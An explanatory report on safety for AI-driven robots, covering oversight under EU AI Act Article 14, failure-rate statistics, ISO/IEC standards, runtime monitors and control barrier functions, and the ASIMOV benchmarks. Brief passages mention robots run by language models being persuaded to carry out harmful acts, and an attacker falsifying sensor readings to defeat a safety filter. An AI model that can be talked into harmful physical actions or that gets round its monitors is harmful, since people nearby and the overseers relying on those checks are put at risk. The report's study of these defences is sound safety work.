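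When Digit 5 detects someone nearby, it can move out of the way, stand still or lower itself into a seated position. The choice depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected", chief technology officer Pras Velagapudi told Ars Technica (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). In Agility's video, the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. It also gives visible and audible signals before it moves. The detection software runs on Nvidia's safety platform, and an independent safety controller backs it up.

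Sitting down makes sense for a robot of this size. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) gives the robot's height as nearly six feet and its weight as 284 pounds (129 kg), about twice the average in the IEEE group's data. If its centre of mass is halfway up, a fall from standing could release about 1,100 joules. A 50-pound box, the most it can carry, would have to fall about 5 m to release as much energy. A robot already on its knees has less far to fall and can rest without balancing, provided the pose is stable without power.

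However, the approach depends on timing. Kneeling takes longer than braking a wheel, and the robot is still moving while it kneels. Someone who comes round a corner 2 m away at 1.6 m/s reaches the robot in 1.25 seconds. A buyer would want to know how long each response takes, how often the robot misses a person, and what happens if it loses power halfway down. Claims Journal notes that legged humanoids remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar robots on wheels. Koetsier expects early access to Digit 5 in mid-2027 and wider availability late that year. If that timeline and the one for ISO 25785-1 both hold, customers will be using the robot before the standard is finished.

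### When permission or the connection ends midway

A robot may also have to stop because someone has withdrawn permission for its task, even when it is working properly and nobody is in danger. A supervisor may cancel the order for the blue crate, or a security team may suspend the account that issued it. A database can undo a half-finished transaction, but Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions do not work this way and that stopping partway can create a new risk. He distinguishes withdrawn authorisation from a fault or a hazard, since an action can be safe and still lack permission.

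His answer is to approve an exit for each stage of a task in advance. For the warehouse robot, such a plan might look like this:

| When permission ends | If the robot simply froze | A possible approved exit |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to the shelf | It would block the aisle | Pull to the side, then switch off |
| Gripper closed, crate still on the shelf | The arm would stick out at head height | Let go, fold the arm, switch off |
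| Crate in the air | The crate would hang over the aisle | Lower it onto the nearest clear surface |
| Crate halfway onto the table | The crate might tip over | Finish pushing it on, then let go |

In the last row, the safest exit is to complete the movement. The plan therefore has to separate permission to finish from permission to start something new, and limit how long the exit may take. An emergency stop overrides the whole plan, because somebody may already be in the way.

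Some factories already have parts of such a plan, such as standard state models for packaging machines and batch processes, or valves that move to a set position when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises checking what these cover. He proposes a test that withdraws permission at random moments and compares the machine's behavior with the approved exit. The company should also record who approved the exit and how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

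A lost connection is harder to handle, because the message that withdraws permission may never arrive. One solution is to let permission expire unless the server keeps renewing it. If each renewal lasts 10 seconds, a robot that loses its connection begins its exit within 10 seconds, whether or not anyone tried to stop it. A shorter period makes the exit begin sooner but causes more interruptions when the wireless network falters. The exit, like any safe stop, must run on the robot.

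### Human oversight at machine speed

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a robot, halting safely depends on all the engineering described above and on a person pressing the button in time.

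Studies of drivers give an idea of how long that takes. Marc Green's review *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000) puts the time to brake at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and about 1.5 seconds for those who are surprised. Taking over from automation takes longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds after only watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. One person took more than 25 seconds.

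The table converts these times into distance for the warehouse robot and a person who approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s.

| Who or what reacts | Reaction time | Distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard safety system from the earlier example | 0.1 s | 0.26 m |
| Person who expects to brake | 0.7 s | 1.8 m |
| Person taken by surprise | 1.5 s | 3.9 m |
| Person resuming control after watching | 4.6 s | 12 m |
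| Person resuming control after reading | 6.1 s | 16 m |

Drivers' reaction times are an imperfect guide to how quickly people can stop a robot. A worker with a thumb on the stop button may be faster than someone moving a foot to a pedal, and people hurry more in an emergency than in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator. But a supervisor in another building also has to notice the right screen and work out what it shows. Even a 1.5-second delay is often too long in a warehouse aisle.

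More time would not solve the other problem, automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this tendency. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested students who monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Those without an automated aid responded to 97% of a set of important events, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. Experts are susceptible too. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) found that very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right category, but only 46% when it suggested the wrong one, even though they did not have to keep up with a moving machine. Awareness of the bias is therefore a weak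 safeguard, especially with a robot that nearly always behaves well, because people tend to stop checking such systems.

### Setting limits beforehand and supervising fleets

Defenders of human oversight can reply that people can oversee a robot without catching each dangerous movement themselves. They can decide in advance how fast the robot may drive, where it may go, what it may lift and how it should exit each task. Automatic safety functions then enforce those decisions within milliseconds, while people review the results and deal with problems that can wait. Article 14 is compatible with this approach because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and it allows measures that the provider builds in before sale.

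This division of labour is better for anything with a hard deadline, though it changes the supervisor's job more than it reduces it. According to Prather and Keller, whose group collected 50 survey responses on how people and humanoids should interact, a supervisor can mostly monitor when tasks are routine and few people are around. In crowded or unfamiliar settings, the supervisor has to follow the robot's surroundings remotely, make quick decisions and coordinate with people nearby. The group warns that overloading the supervisor can create further hazards.

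Supervisors are more likely to be overloaded when they oversee a fleet. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a person stop a robot instantly and on systems that monitor the area beyond the robot's own sensors. The pendant helps someone who is standing next to the right robot, but a fleet also needs enough supervisors. If each of 150 robots needs two minutes of attention an hour, five people would be busy without a break. If a faulty update made all 150 robots need two minutes of help at once, those five people would take an hour to get through them.

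Something similar happened to Waymo's robotaxis in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across part of San Francisco. The cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm first. Waymo reported that so many requests arrived together that staff answered some late, and stationary cars added to the congestion. Asking for confirmation was a cautious procedure for a car at one dark junction, but Waymo did not have enough staff to handle hundreds of dark junctions at once.

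Limits set beforehand also cover only situations that somebody foresaw, so people still need a way to intervene in others. An oversight rule for robots could require the manufacturer to list each decision it leaves to a person, state how many seconds that person will have, and show in trials that ordinary supervisors can decide in that time while watching a full fleet. If they can't, the manufacturer would have to give the decision to an automatic safety function or slow the robot down until they can.

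## Proving that a learned component is reliable enough

An automatic safety function that takes over a decision from a supervisor has to work nearly every time. Functional safety standards set a numerical limit on dangerous failures, which are those that leave people without the function's protection. The warehouse robot's scanner fails dangerously if it stops reporting people. If it reports somebody who isn't there and the robot stops, the failure normally counts as safe, even if it inconveniences the operator.

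For functions that act often or all the time, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849 set these limits per hour:

| Dangerous failures per hour | SIL (IEC 61508) | PL (ISO 13849) | Upper limit in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | a | One in 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | b | One in 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | c | One in about 333,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | d | One in 1 million hours |
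| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 | e | One in 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4 | none | One in 100 million hours |

Engineers can calculate such a rate for hardware from manufacturers' data on wear. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development methods, such as reviews and tests against a specification, which become stricter at each higher SIL. A learned component has no wear to measure and no complete specification to review it against, so developers usually have only a performance score.

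### Benchmark scores and failure rates

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, an article from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, calculate that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and acting as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day.

If that robot works around the clock, it makes about four mistakes an hour. Most will be harmless, but even if only one in 1,000 endangers somebody, the robot will make a dangerous mistake about every ten days. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in 114 years, during which the robot would make about 417 million movements.

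The two figures also measure different things. A benchmark records a failure if the robot puts a crate on the wrong table, but a success if it delivers the crate correctly and its arm passes a centimetre from somebody's face on the way. A developer could therefore raise the score from 99% to 99.9% without making the robot any less dangerous.

### The rule of three

The direct way to find a failure rate is to run the robot and count. Suppose dangerous failures occur independently of each other at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of getting through T hours without one is then:

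P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

A robot with a high failure rate can still get through T hours by luck, but the higher the rate, the less likely that is. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run of T hours would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λT = ln 20 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/T

Under the statistical rule of three, a tester who observes no failures in T hours can reject any failure rate above 3/T per hour, because a higher rate would have caused at least one failure with more than 95% probability.

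Showing that the rate is below one in a million per hour, the limit for SIL 2 and performance level d, therefore takes 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. That is 342 years for one robot, or 125 days for 1,000 robots working day and night. Showing SIL 3 takes ten times as long, about three and a half years for the same 1,000 robots. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 and the test takes 58% longer. This assumes the company doesn't change the software after the failure, but few companies would want to leave it unchanged.

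Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also rejected the shortcut of having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. The reliability calculation for that method works only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if the only evidence is T hours of operation without a failure, the chance of another T hours without one is only about even.

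Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same statistics to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. Large fleets have made such distances more feasible. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, though over many versions of its software.

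### Why an update or a new site breaks the calculation

The formula holds only while the failure rate λ stays constant. An update replaces the model with one that has a different and unknown rate. The new model may be better on average but worse at recognising somebody who is kneeling. If the company updates its 1,000 robots every 30 days, each version accumulates 720,000 hours. Even with no failures in that time, the company can only claim a rate below about 4 in a million per hour, which is enough for performance level b. To reach level d between updates, it would need about 4,200 robots.

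This strict reading discards a good deal of information. A small, well-understood change to one part of the software probably leaves most of the old evidence valid. But retraining a neural network can change its behaviour anywhere, so engineers cannot easily tell which evidence still holds. The rules on re-approval therefore need to specify how much to test again.

The recorded hours also have to come from conditions like those the robot will later work in. A million hours of night shifts in an empty stockroom provide almost no evidence about whether it will stop for people. Hours in a stockroom with trained staff provide little evidence about how it will behave in a shop with toddlers, mirrors and wet floors. Someone also has to notice every failure. If the robot fails to detect a worker who happens to step aside in time, the log will show an hour without failures.

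### From the simulator and the lab to the field

A data centre can test thousands of virtual robots at once, but the simulator has to reproduce friction, lighting and human behaviour well enough for rare failures to appear as often as they would in reality. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap. Conditions in a tidy laboratory also differ from those in the place where the robot ends up working.

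ASTM International, an American standards organisation, and Enterprise Singapore, a Singaporean government agency, published their *White Paper on Embodied AI* in June 2026. The white paper states that "statistical evidence" shows that an AI policy (the model that chooses a robot's actions) with 95% accuracy in a controlled lab often drops to 60% in the field, but it cites no study for this.

The same two numbers appear in *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that was online by March 2026. The essay gives them as a hypothetical, in which a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in the lab "might drop" to 60% in deployment. It gives no data either, and a later example uses a drop from 95% to 80%. The essay is probably the origin of the claim, although the white paper does not cite it. Until someone produces measurements, the drop to 60% is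 only an illustration and does not justify a test requirement.

As a16z points out, a policy that fails half the time on the 10% of cases that differ from its training can still score 95% overall. Its success rate in the field depends on how common those cases are. In a warehouse where they make up 40% of the work, the same policy would succeed at most 80% of the time.

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore sensibly recommend certifying a robot for a defined setting, such as a hospital ward or an outdoor loading dock, instead of for general use. A tester can then at least ask whether the test conditions match the setting on the certificate. This recommendation does not depend on the 60% figure.

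### How ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI

Functional safety experts and AI experts first addressed these problems together in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards has since adopted it as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI both by its role in safety and by how far existing methods can verify it.

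The first scale is the usage level. The examples in the right-hand column apply it to the warehouse robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera model that detects people and triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automatic decisions | A model that checks whether the scanner's window is dirty |
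| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that writes code for the stop function |
| B2 | Used only during development, without automatic decisions | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The VLA, which determines how often the robot drives towards people |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A stock-counting model on a separate computer |

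The VLA's place at level C is easy to overlook because the VLA has no part in the emergency stop. But if it heads towards people twice as often, the robot will rely on the stop twice as often.

The second scale has three technology classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand would qualify. In Class II, the existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. In Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. Parts of one component can fall into different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may belong to Class I, while the deep learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III.

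The report's main result comes from combining the two scales. Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level, and for any class at level D because the separation provides the protection. Class II at levels A to C needs additional requirements, and the report has no solution for Class III at those levels. The report also requires models at levels A to C to finish learning before they go into service, because a model that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Only level D models may keep learning in service.

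For Class II, the report divides the AI into three stages: collecting data, learning from it, and producing outputs. Developers define the properties they want at each stage, choose methods to achieve them, and derive criteria for accepting the result. For a camera model, they might require the collected data to include enough images of people kneeling or carrying boxes.

Two German occupational safety experts, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, criticised a draft of this scheme in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*. They noted that the technology class depends on whether the AI complies with functional safety standards, not on the features of the technology itself, even though the report was written because those standards did not address AI. The usage levels ignore how dangerous the machine is, so a camera model that stops a slow cart gets the same level as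 one that stops a fast arm. The published edition still defines the classes by compliance. The scheme is therefore more useful for finding where evidence is missing than for deciding how much risk a model poses.

### ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor

TR 5469 is a technical report and contains no requirements, but its content will become requirements in the next version of IEC 61508, according to slides by exida (2025), a functional safety consultancy. In the meantime, the same two groups of experts are writing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that an assessor could check a product against. BSI's original proposal for the specification, *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, says it is needed because existing general standards do not cover safety-critical AI comprehensively, which makes such AI hard for industries to adopt.

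The specification has three parts:

- Part 1 will contain the requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* describes its scope as AI within a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI tools for designing or verifying safety functions.
- Part 2 will give guidance on the same three uses. The proposal for it, BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, adds general considerations on how security threats can affect safety.
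- Part 3 will contain worked examples and no requirements of its own.

Companies will have to use Part 1 of ISO/IEC TS 22440 together with the functional safety standard for their product, such as IEC 61508 or ISO 13849. ISO/IEC registered Parts 1 and 2 as projects in May 2024 and closed the vote on the committee draft of Part 3 in April 2026 (stage 30.60). The specification was still a draft at the end of June, when the engineering consultancy Reynolds & Moore presented it in the webinar *ISO/IEC TS 22440 inside the standard* (2026), so its requirements may change.

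The IET, a British engineering institution, reported on a presentation of the draft at the European Robotics Forum 2026. Under the draft, developers would analyse possible faults, reduce them, test the system, assess its performance statistically and monitor it in use. The faults include some that conventional hardware does not have, such as training data that leaves out certain situations or slowly goes out of date. The statistical assessment would need explicit confidence levels and representative data.

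The rule of three, which works for encounters as well as hours, shows how demanding such a confidence level could be. After n encounters without a miss, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n. If the camera model detects everyone in 30,000 separate test encounters, it could still miss one person in 10,000. If somebody walks into the robot's path ten times an hour, that could mean a miss every 1,000 hours, a rate ten times the limit for even the lowest performance level. Demonstrating level d would take 30 million encounters without a miss, and neighbouring frames from the same video would not count as separate encounters.

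A specification that required this much evidence from testing alone would exclude nearly every learned model from level d, but requiring much less would give the same label to a weaker guarantee. Part 1 will have to specify what else can make up for less test evidence, such as a second sensor of another type that detects what the camera misses.

### Hazards without faults

Some standards instead address how a machine could hurt someone when nothing in it is broken. For cars, ISO 21448 covers this under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Simkin (2021) summarises its subject as hazards from functional insufficiencies in the specification or performance of the system. For example, a camera has a performance insufficiency if it has no fault but cannot make out a dark coat against a dark wall, and a specification is insufficient if it never mentions people on stepladders.

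Engineers who use ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn such a weakness into a hazard. They sort scenarios by whether each is known and whether it is hazardous. They then redesign the system or restrict its use to deal with the known hazards, and search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. For the warehouse robot, the list might include a polished floor that reflects the laser, a worker lying under a shelf, and a life-size cardboard figure in a promotional display. This method finds problems that an average failure rate would hide. Its weakness is that it is hard to know when to stop searching, so engineers still have to decide how much testing is enough.

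ISO extended this work to learned components in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, manage training data with the same care as other safety-related work, and assemble an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also have to monitor the AI after sale. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) told a European Space Agency conference, in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, that most of the standard's technical content would be useful well outside the car industry.

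That seems right for robots, though a developer borrowing from ISO/PAS 8800 would have trouble finding the point inside a VLA where "detect the person" ends and "move the arm" begins. Car makers usually have separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path, and can set requirements for each. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) recommended allowing machine learning in cars only within such components, because an end-to-end model, which goes straight from sensor data to control commands, rules out most techniques for system safety. A VLA comes close to that kind of model.

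### The safety case

Under UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, the main document is a safety case written by the developer. This is an argument that breaks down a claim such as "this robot is acceptably safe in this stockroom" into smaller claims, each with evidence and stated assumptions. The standard lists many topics that the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no pass mark for a neural network and prescribes no particular technology.

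A safety case for the warehouse robot could combine evidence that no single test provides:

- The scanner stops the wheels within 150 ms at performance level d, as its certificate and a measurement on site show.
- The VLA cannot raise the speed limit, because a separate controller enforces it.
- The fleet has worked 300,000 hours with this software version without a dangerous failure, so the rate is probably below one in 100,000 hours.
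- Only trained adults enter the stockroom, because the door needs a badge.

The last line is an assumption the company has to keep true. UL 4600 therefore also calls for indicators that show during use whether the argument still holds. If children appeared in camera footage, or the number of emergency stops tripled, the company would have to revisit its safety case.

A developer can write a persuasive safety case for an unsafe product, as has happened with conventional machines. Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, had a safety case, but it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found the safety case full of errors and blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent assessor with the time and expertise to look for flaws in the safety case is therefore as important as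 the safety case itself, but few assessors have both for large robot models.

### Whether a learned model belongs in a safety function

Many engineers would avoid the problem by keeping learned models out of safety functions, and several standards bodies have taken this position. According to *AI at work* (2021), a 2020 ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI referred designers of safety-critical functions to conventional devices such as light barriers. An ISO report on machine learning in machinery excludes AI in safety-related sensors and controls from its scope, according to its entry in the AI Standards Hub (2021).

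The case against using a learned component is strong wherever a conventional sensor can do the job. A safety scanner has a fixed specification, known ways of failing and a calculated failure rate. Nobody can list all the ways a model with billions of parameters might fail, or prove mathematically that it won't. If a scanner already protects people near the robot, a company gains little by giving the same task to a component whose reliability it cannot show.

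The other side argues that no conventional sensor can detect some hazards, so keeping AI out of the safety function leaves those hazards without any protection. A light barrier detects that something has interrupted its beam but cannot distinguish a hand from a crate. No one can put light barriers around a car on a public road, where it has to recognise a child between parked vehicles and ignore a plastic bag. The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco needed to recognise that a person was underneath it, which a simple distance measurement does not show.

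*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes how the burden of proof could shift. Kindermann heads functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and takes part in the work on TS 22440. He writes that an engineer who used AI in a safety function would now have to defend that choice after an accident, but that one day an engineer may have to explain why he did not use AI that would have prevented the accident. Some of his colleagues think that day will never come, and others think it has already come for simpler applications. He also complains about developers who feed data into a system and celebrate when it behaves well, without managing requirements or versions.

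A compromise is available for many robots. A conventional safety function meets the required performance level by itself, and a learned model may trigger additional stops but never cancel one. TR 5469 allows for this at level C, which includes AI that reduces risk further and whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. The warehouse robot's camera could then stop the arm for a hand that the scanner, mounted at ankle height, cannot detect. (Designers can also leave the AI in charge of the task and have a simpler monitor limit what it does.)

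One drawback of the compromise is false alarms. An unnecessary stop in a stockroom wastes a few seconds, but a car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway, or a humanoid that kneels in front of a forklift, creates a new hazard. The compromise also works only while the conventional function is sufficient. If the company finds that the camera detects nearly everyone and raises the driving speed beyond what the scanner can handle, the camera becomes part of the safety function, and the company has to prove the camera's reliability after all.

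## Independent monitors that limit what the AI can do

A company that cannot prove its VLA reliable can still use it if a runtime monitor keeps the VLA's mistakes from hurting anyone. A runtime monitor is a simpler, separately verified system that watches an AI controller and overrides it when it nears a set limit. The company can then assume that the VLA will sometimes be wrong, but it must prove that the monitor, whose behaviour engineers can specify in full, is reliable. The Oxford Martin School article *AI robots can go rogue*, by an Oxford researcher, calls for such safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right".

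### The Simplex design

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. A capable but unproven controller does the work. In the warehouse robot, this is the VLA.
2. A simple, proven controller can only bring the machine to a safe state. Here, it brakes the wheels and holds the arm still.
3. A monitor measures the robot's position and speed many times a second. Each time, it calculates whether the simple controller could still stop the robot safely if the VLA stayed in charge for one more cycle.
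4. A switching rule connects the motors to the VLA while the answer is yes, and to the simple controller as soon as it is no.

The third part, the switching rule, is the hardest to design. A monitor that acts only after the robot has crossed a limit is too late, because the robot still needs time to stop. Engineers therefore work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can recover, and the monitor takes control from the VLA when the robot reaches the edge of that set. The rule also needs a condition for giving control back, such as requiring the robot to be some margin inside the set. Without a margin, the VLA might immediately repeat the same command, and the robot would jerk as control switched back and forth.

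Sha's 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight control software was new and sophisticated, while a secondary controller used the control laws of the older 747, with which engineers had decades of experience.

In a Simplex robot, a dangerous command from the VLA causes an accident only if the monitor, the switch or the simple controller also fails, so those three parts have to meet the required performance level but the VLA doesn't have to. This assumes that the VLA and the monitor do not fail for the same reason. If both rely on one camera, a dirty lens could make the VLA drive the robot towards a worker and keep the monitor from detecting the worker. The monitor therefore needs its own sensor, and preferably its own processor and power supply.

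### ASTM F3269

Aviation already has a standard for this design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, calls the method run-time assurance. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only drones. The current edition was still written with drones in mind but can also apply to crewed aircraft and ground-based aviation systems.

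F3269 has the same four parts as Simplex under other names: a complex function, a recovery function, a safety monitor and a switch. It adds an input manager, which checks the data before the monitor relies on it. In a 2020 presentation, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, Collins Aerospace equated the complex function with a learned component. According to the slides, such a component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting the safety of the aircraft. An appendix to F3269 uses a machine-learning autopilot as a worked example.

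Aircraft makers normally show that software is safe through records of how they developed it. F3269 offers an alternative for functions without such records, such as a component from a car or a program whose source code is unavailable. ASTM says this also speeds up upgrades, because a manufacturer can change the complex function after certification with less new approval work. That would help with VLAs, because every retraining resets their count of failure-free hours. But the manufacturer still has to check that the monitor suits the new model, which may trigger it more often.

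The standard sets no failure rate; a separate safety assessment determines how dependable each part must be. It does not cover the integration of hardware and software, and according to a note, some uses will not fit the architecture. It also allows a person to serve as the recovery function. A pilot at high altitude may have time to step in, but a supervisor in a warehouse aisle who needs 1.5 seconds to react does not.

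### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the VLA's command completely, even if the command is only slightly too fast. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. Engineers define a function h of the robot's state x (its position, speed and so on) that is zero or positive whenever the robot is safe:

h(x) ≥ 0

For a warehouse robot driving straight towards a shelf, a suitable function is:

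h = d − d_min − v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to the shelf, d_min the margin the robot must keep, v its speed and a its braking deceleration. The last term is the braking distance, so h is the distance to spare if the robot brakes now. Suppose the shelf is 1.0 m away, the margin is 0.5 m and the robot brakes at 2 m/s². Then:

1.0 − 0.5 − v²/4 ≥ 0

v² ≤ 2

v ≤ 1.41 m/s

If the VLA requests 2 m/s, the robot would need 1.0 m to brake and would stop just as it touched the shelf. The filter therefore cuts the request to 1.41 m/s, the closest safe speed. The limit falls as the robot approaches, to 1.0 m/s at 0.75 m from the shelf and zero at 0.5 m.

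A second condition limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α h(x)

The engineer chooses the constant α, which determines how early the filter steps in. The condition lets h fall quickly when the robot has plenty of room, but not at all when h reaches zero. The filter picks the command closest to the VLA's among those that meet the condition.

Suppose the robot is 1.0 m from the shelf and moving at 1.0 m/s, so h is 0.25 m. With α at 5 per second, h may fall at no more than 1.25 m/s. The VLA commands an acceleration of 1 m/s². Since h falls at a rate of v(1 + u/a), where u is the acceleration, this command would make h fall at 1.5 m/s. The filter cuts the acceleration to 0.5 m/s², which lowers the rate to 1.25 m/s. With α at 2 per second, the robot would already have to brake.

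A robot that starts in the safe set and meets the condition at every moment stays in it. Engineers can prove this mathematically without any information about the VLA, so the method is attractive for controllers that nobody can fully verify. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how often a robot meets such conditions as one test of whether it is controllable. They would also measure how quickly its hardware interlocks respond.

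### Wrong measurements, slippery floors and needless stops

The proof holds for the robot that the equations describe, which may differ from the one in the aisle. *Open questions in physical AI safety*, a forum essay, points out that a safety filter acts on the perceived state of the world, not the real one. If the scanner reports 1.0 m when the shelf is 0.7 m away, a robot moving at 1.41 m/s still stops after 0.5 m, but only 0.2 m from the shelf. (An attacker who falsifies the reading can produce the same error.)

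A sensor can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an AI agent controlled a gripper with tools that reported only the position of its tip, although part of a finger reached 12 mm lower. In six test episodes, the agent moved the tip to 12 mm above the table, and the finger touched the table as the gripper closed. The system also had a check that accepted new safety rules only if they cited a measurement. This check excluded guesses, but it also excluded the fact that the finger reached below the tip, because no tool measured the finger.

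The robot's braking may be weaker than the equations assume. If a wet floor halves it to 1 m/s², a robot driving at the 1.41 m/s that the filter allowed needs the full 1.0 m to stop and reaches the shelf. The usual remedy is to assume worst-case conditions, but that soon makes the robot slow. The table adds pessimistic assumptions one at a time, keeping the distance at 1.0 m and the margin at 0.5 m.

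| Assumption | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Fixed obstacle, dry floor, immediate braking | 1.41 m/s |
| Braking starts 0.1 s late | 1.23 m/s |
| The floor is also wet | 0.90 m/s |
| The obstacle is also a person approaching at 1.6 m/s | 0.19 m/s |

In the last row, the robot barely moves, even if the floor is dry and the person is about to turn into another aisle. Frequent stops cost money and give staff a reason to switch the monitor off. Limits can also conflict. If a person is in front of the robot and a forklift is approaching from behind, there may be no command that satisfies both limits, so the designer has to decide in advance which takes priority.

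### Semantic safety

A robot can stay within every limit described so far and still cause harm. It could hand a child a bottle of drain cleaner while moving slowly, gripping gently and touching nobody. The danger comes from what the object is and who receives it, not from distance or force. Robotics researchers call protection against such harms semantic safety.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, give the example of a robot arm that follows a collision-free path but puts an electronic device in water. They note that control barrier functions handle only hazards that someone has specified in advance as limits on the robot's state. An engineer could write a rule for drain cleaner, but a home contains thousands of objects, and many are dangerous only in combination. Recognising such combinations requires the kind of general knowledge that large AI models have, so the protection again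 depends on a learned model. Such models can also be misled. Researchers have persuaded robots run by language models to carry out harmful acts.

### Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark

Google DeepMind has tested this kind of judgement since 2025 with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues built the first from hospital injury reports and images of real scenes (*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, 2025). It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions.

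*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) introduces the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. One part tests whether a model can assess how likely and severe an injury is. Another tests whether it stays within a particular robot's limits, such as its maximum load, and a third tests whether it detects danger developing in a video. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, reports that every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke at least 30% of the constraints when the task combined the robot's limits, physics and images. Those models are now more than a year old.

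The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, appeared on 30 July 2026 with the Gemini Robotics 2 models. It tests a model that supervises a VLA, in much the same position as a monitor. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the supervising model has to:

- refuse tasks that break operating limits;
- trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close;
- keep the VLA from attempting tasks that are infeasible or unlike its training;
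- ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear.

Google DeepMind put the scores for ASIMOV-Agentic in a separate technical report. The launch announcement instead charts two narrower tests, whose figures Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, sets out:

| Model | Follows safety instructions | Human proximity (1 m) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
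| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
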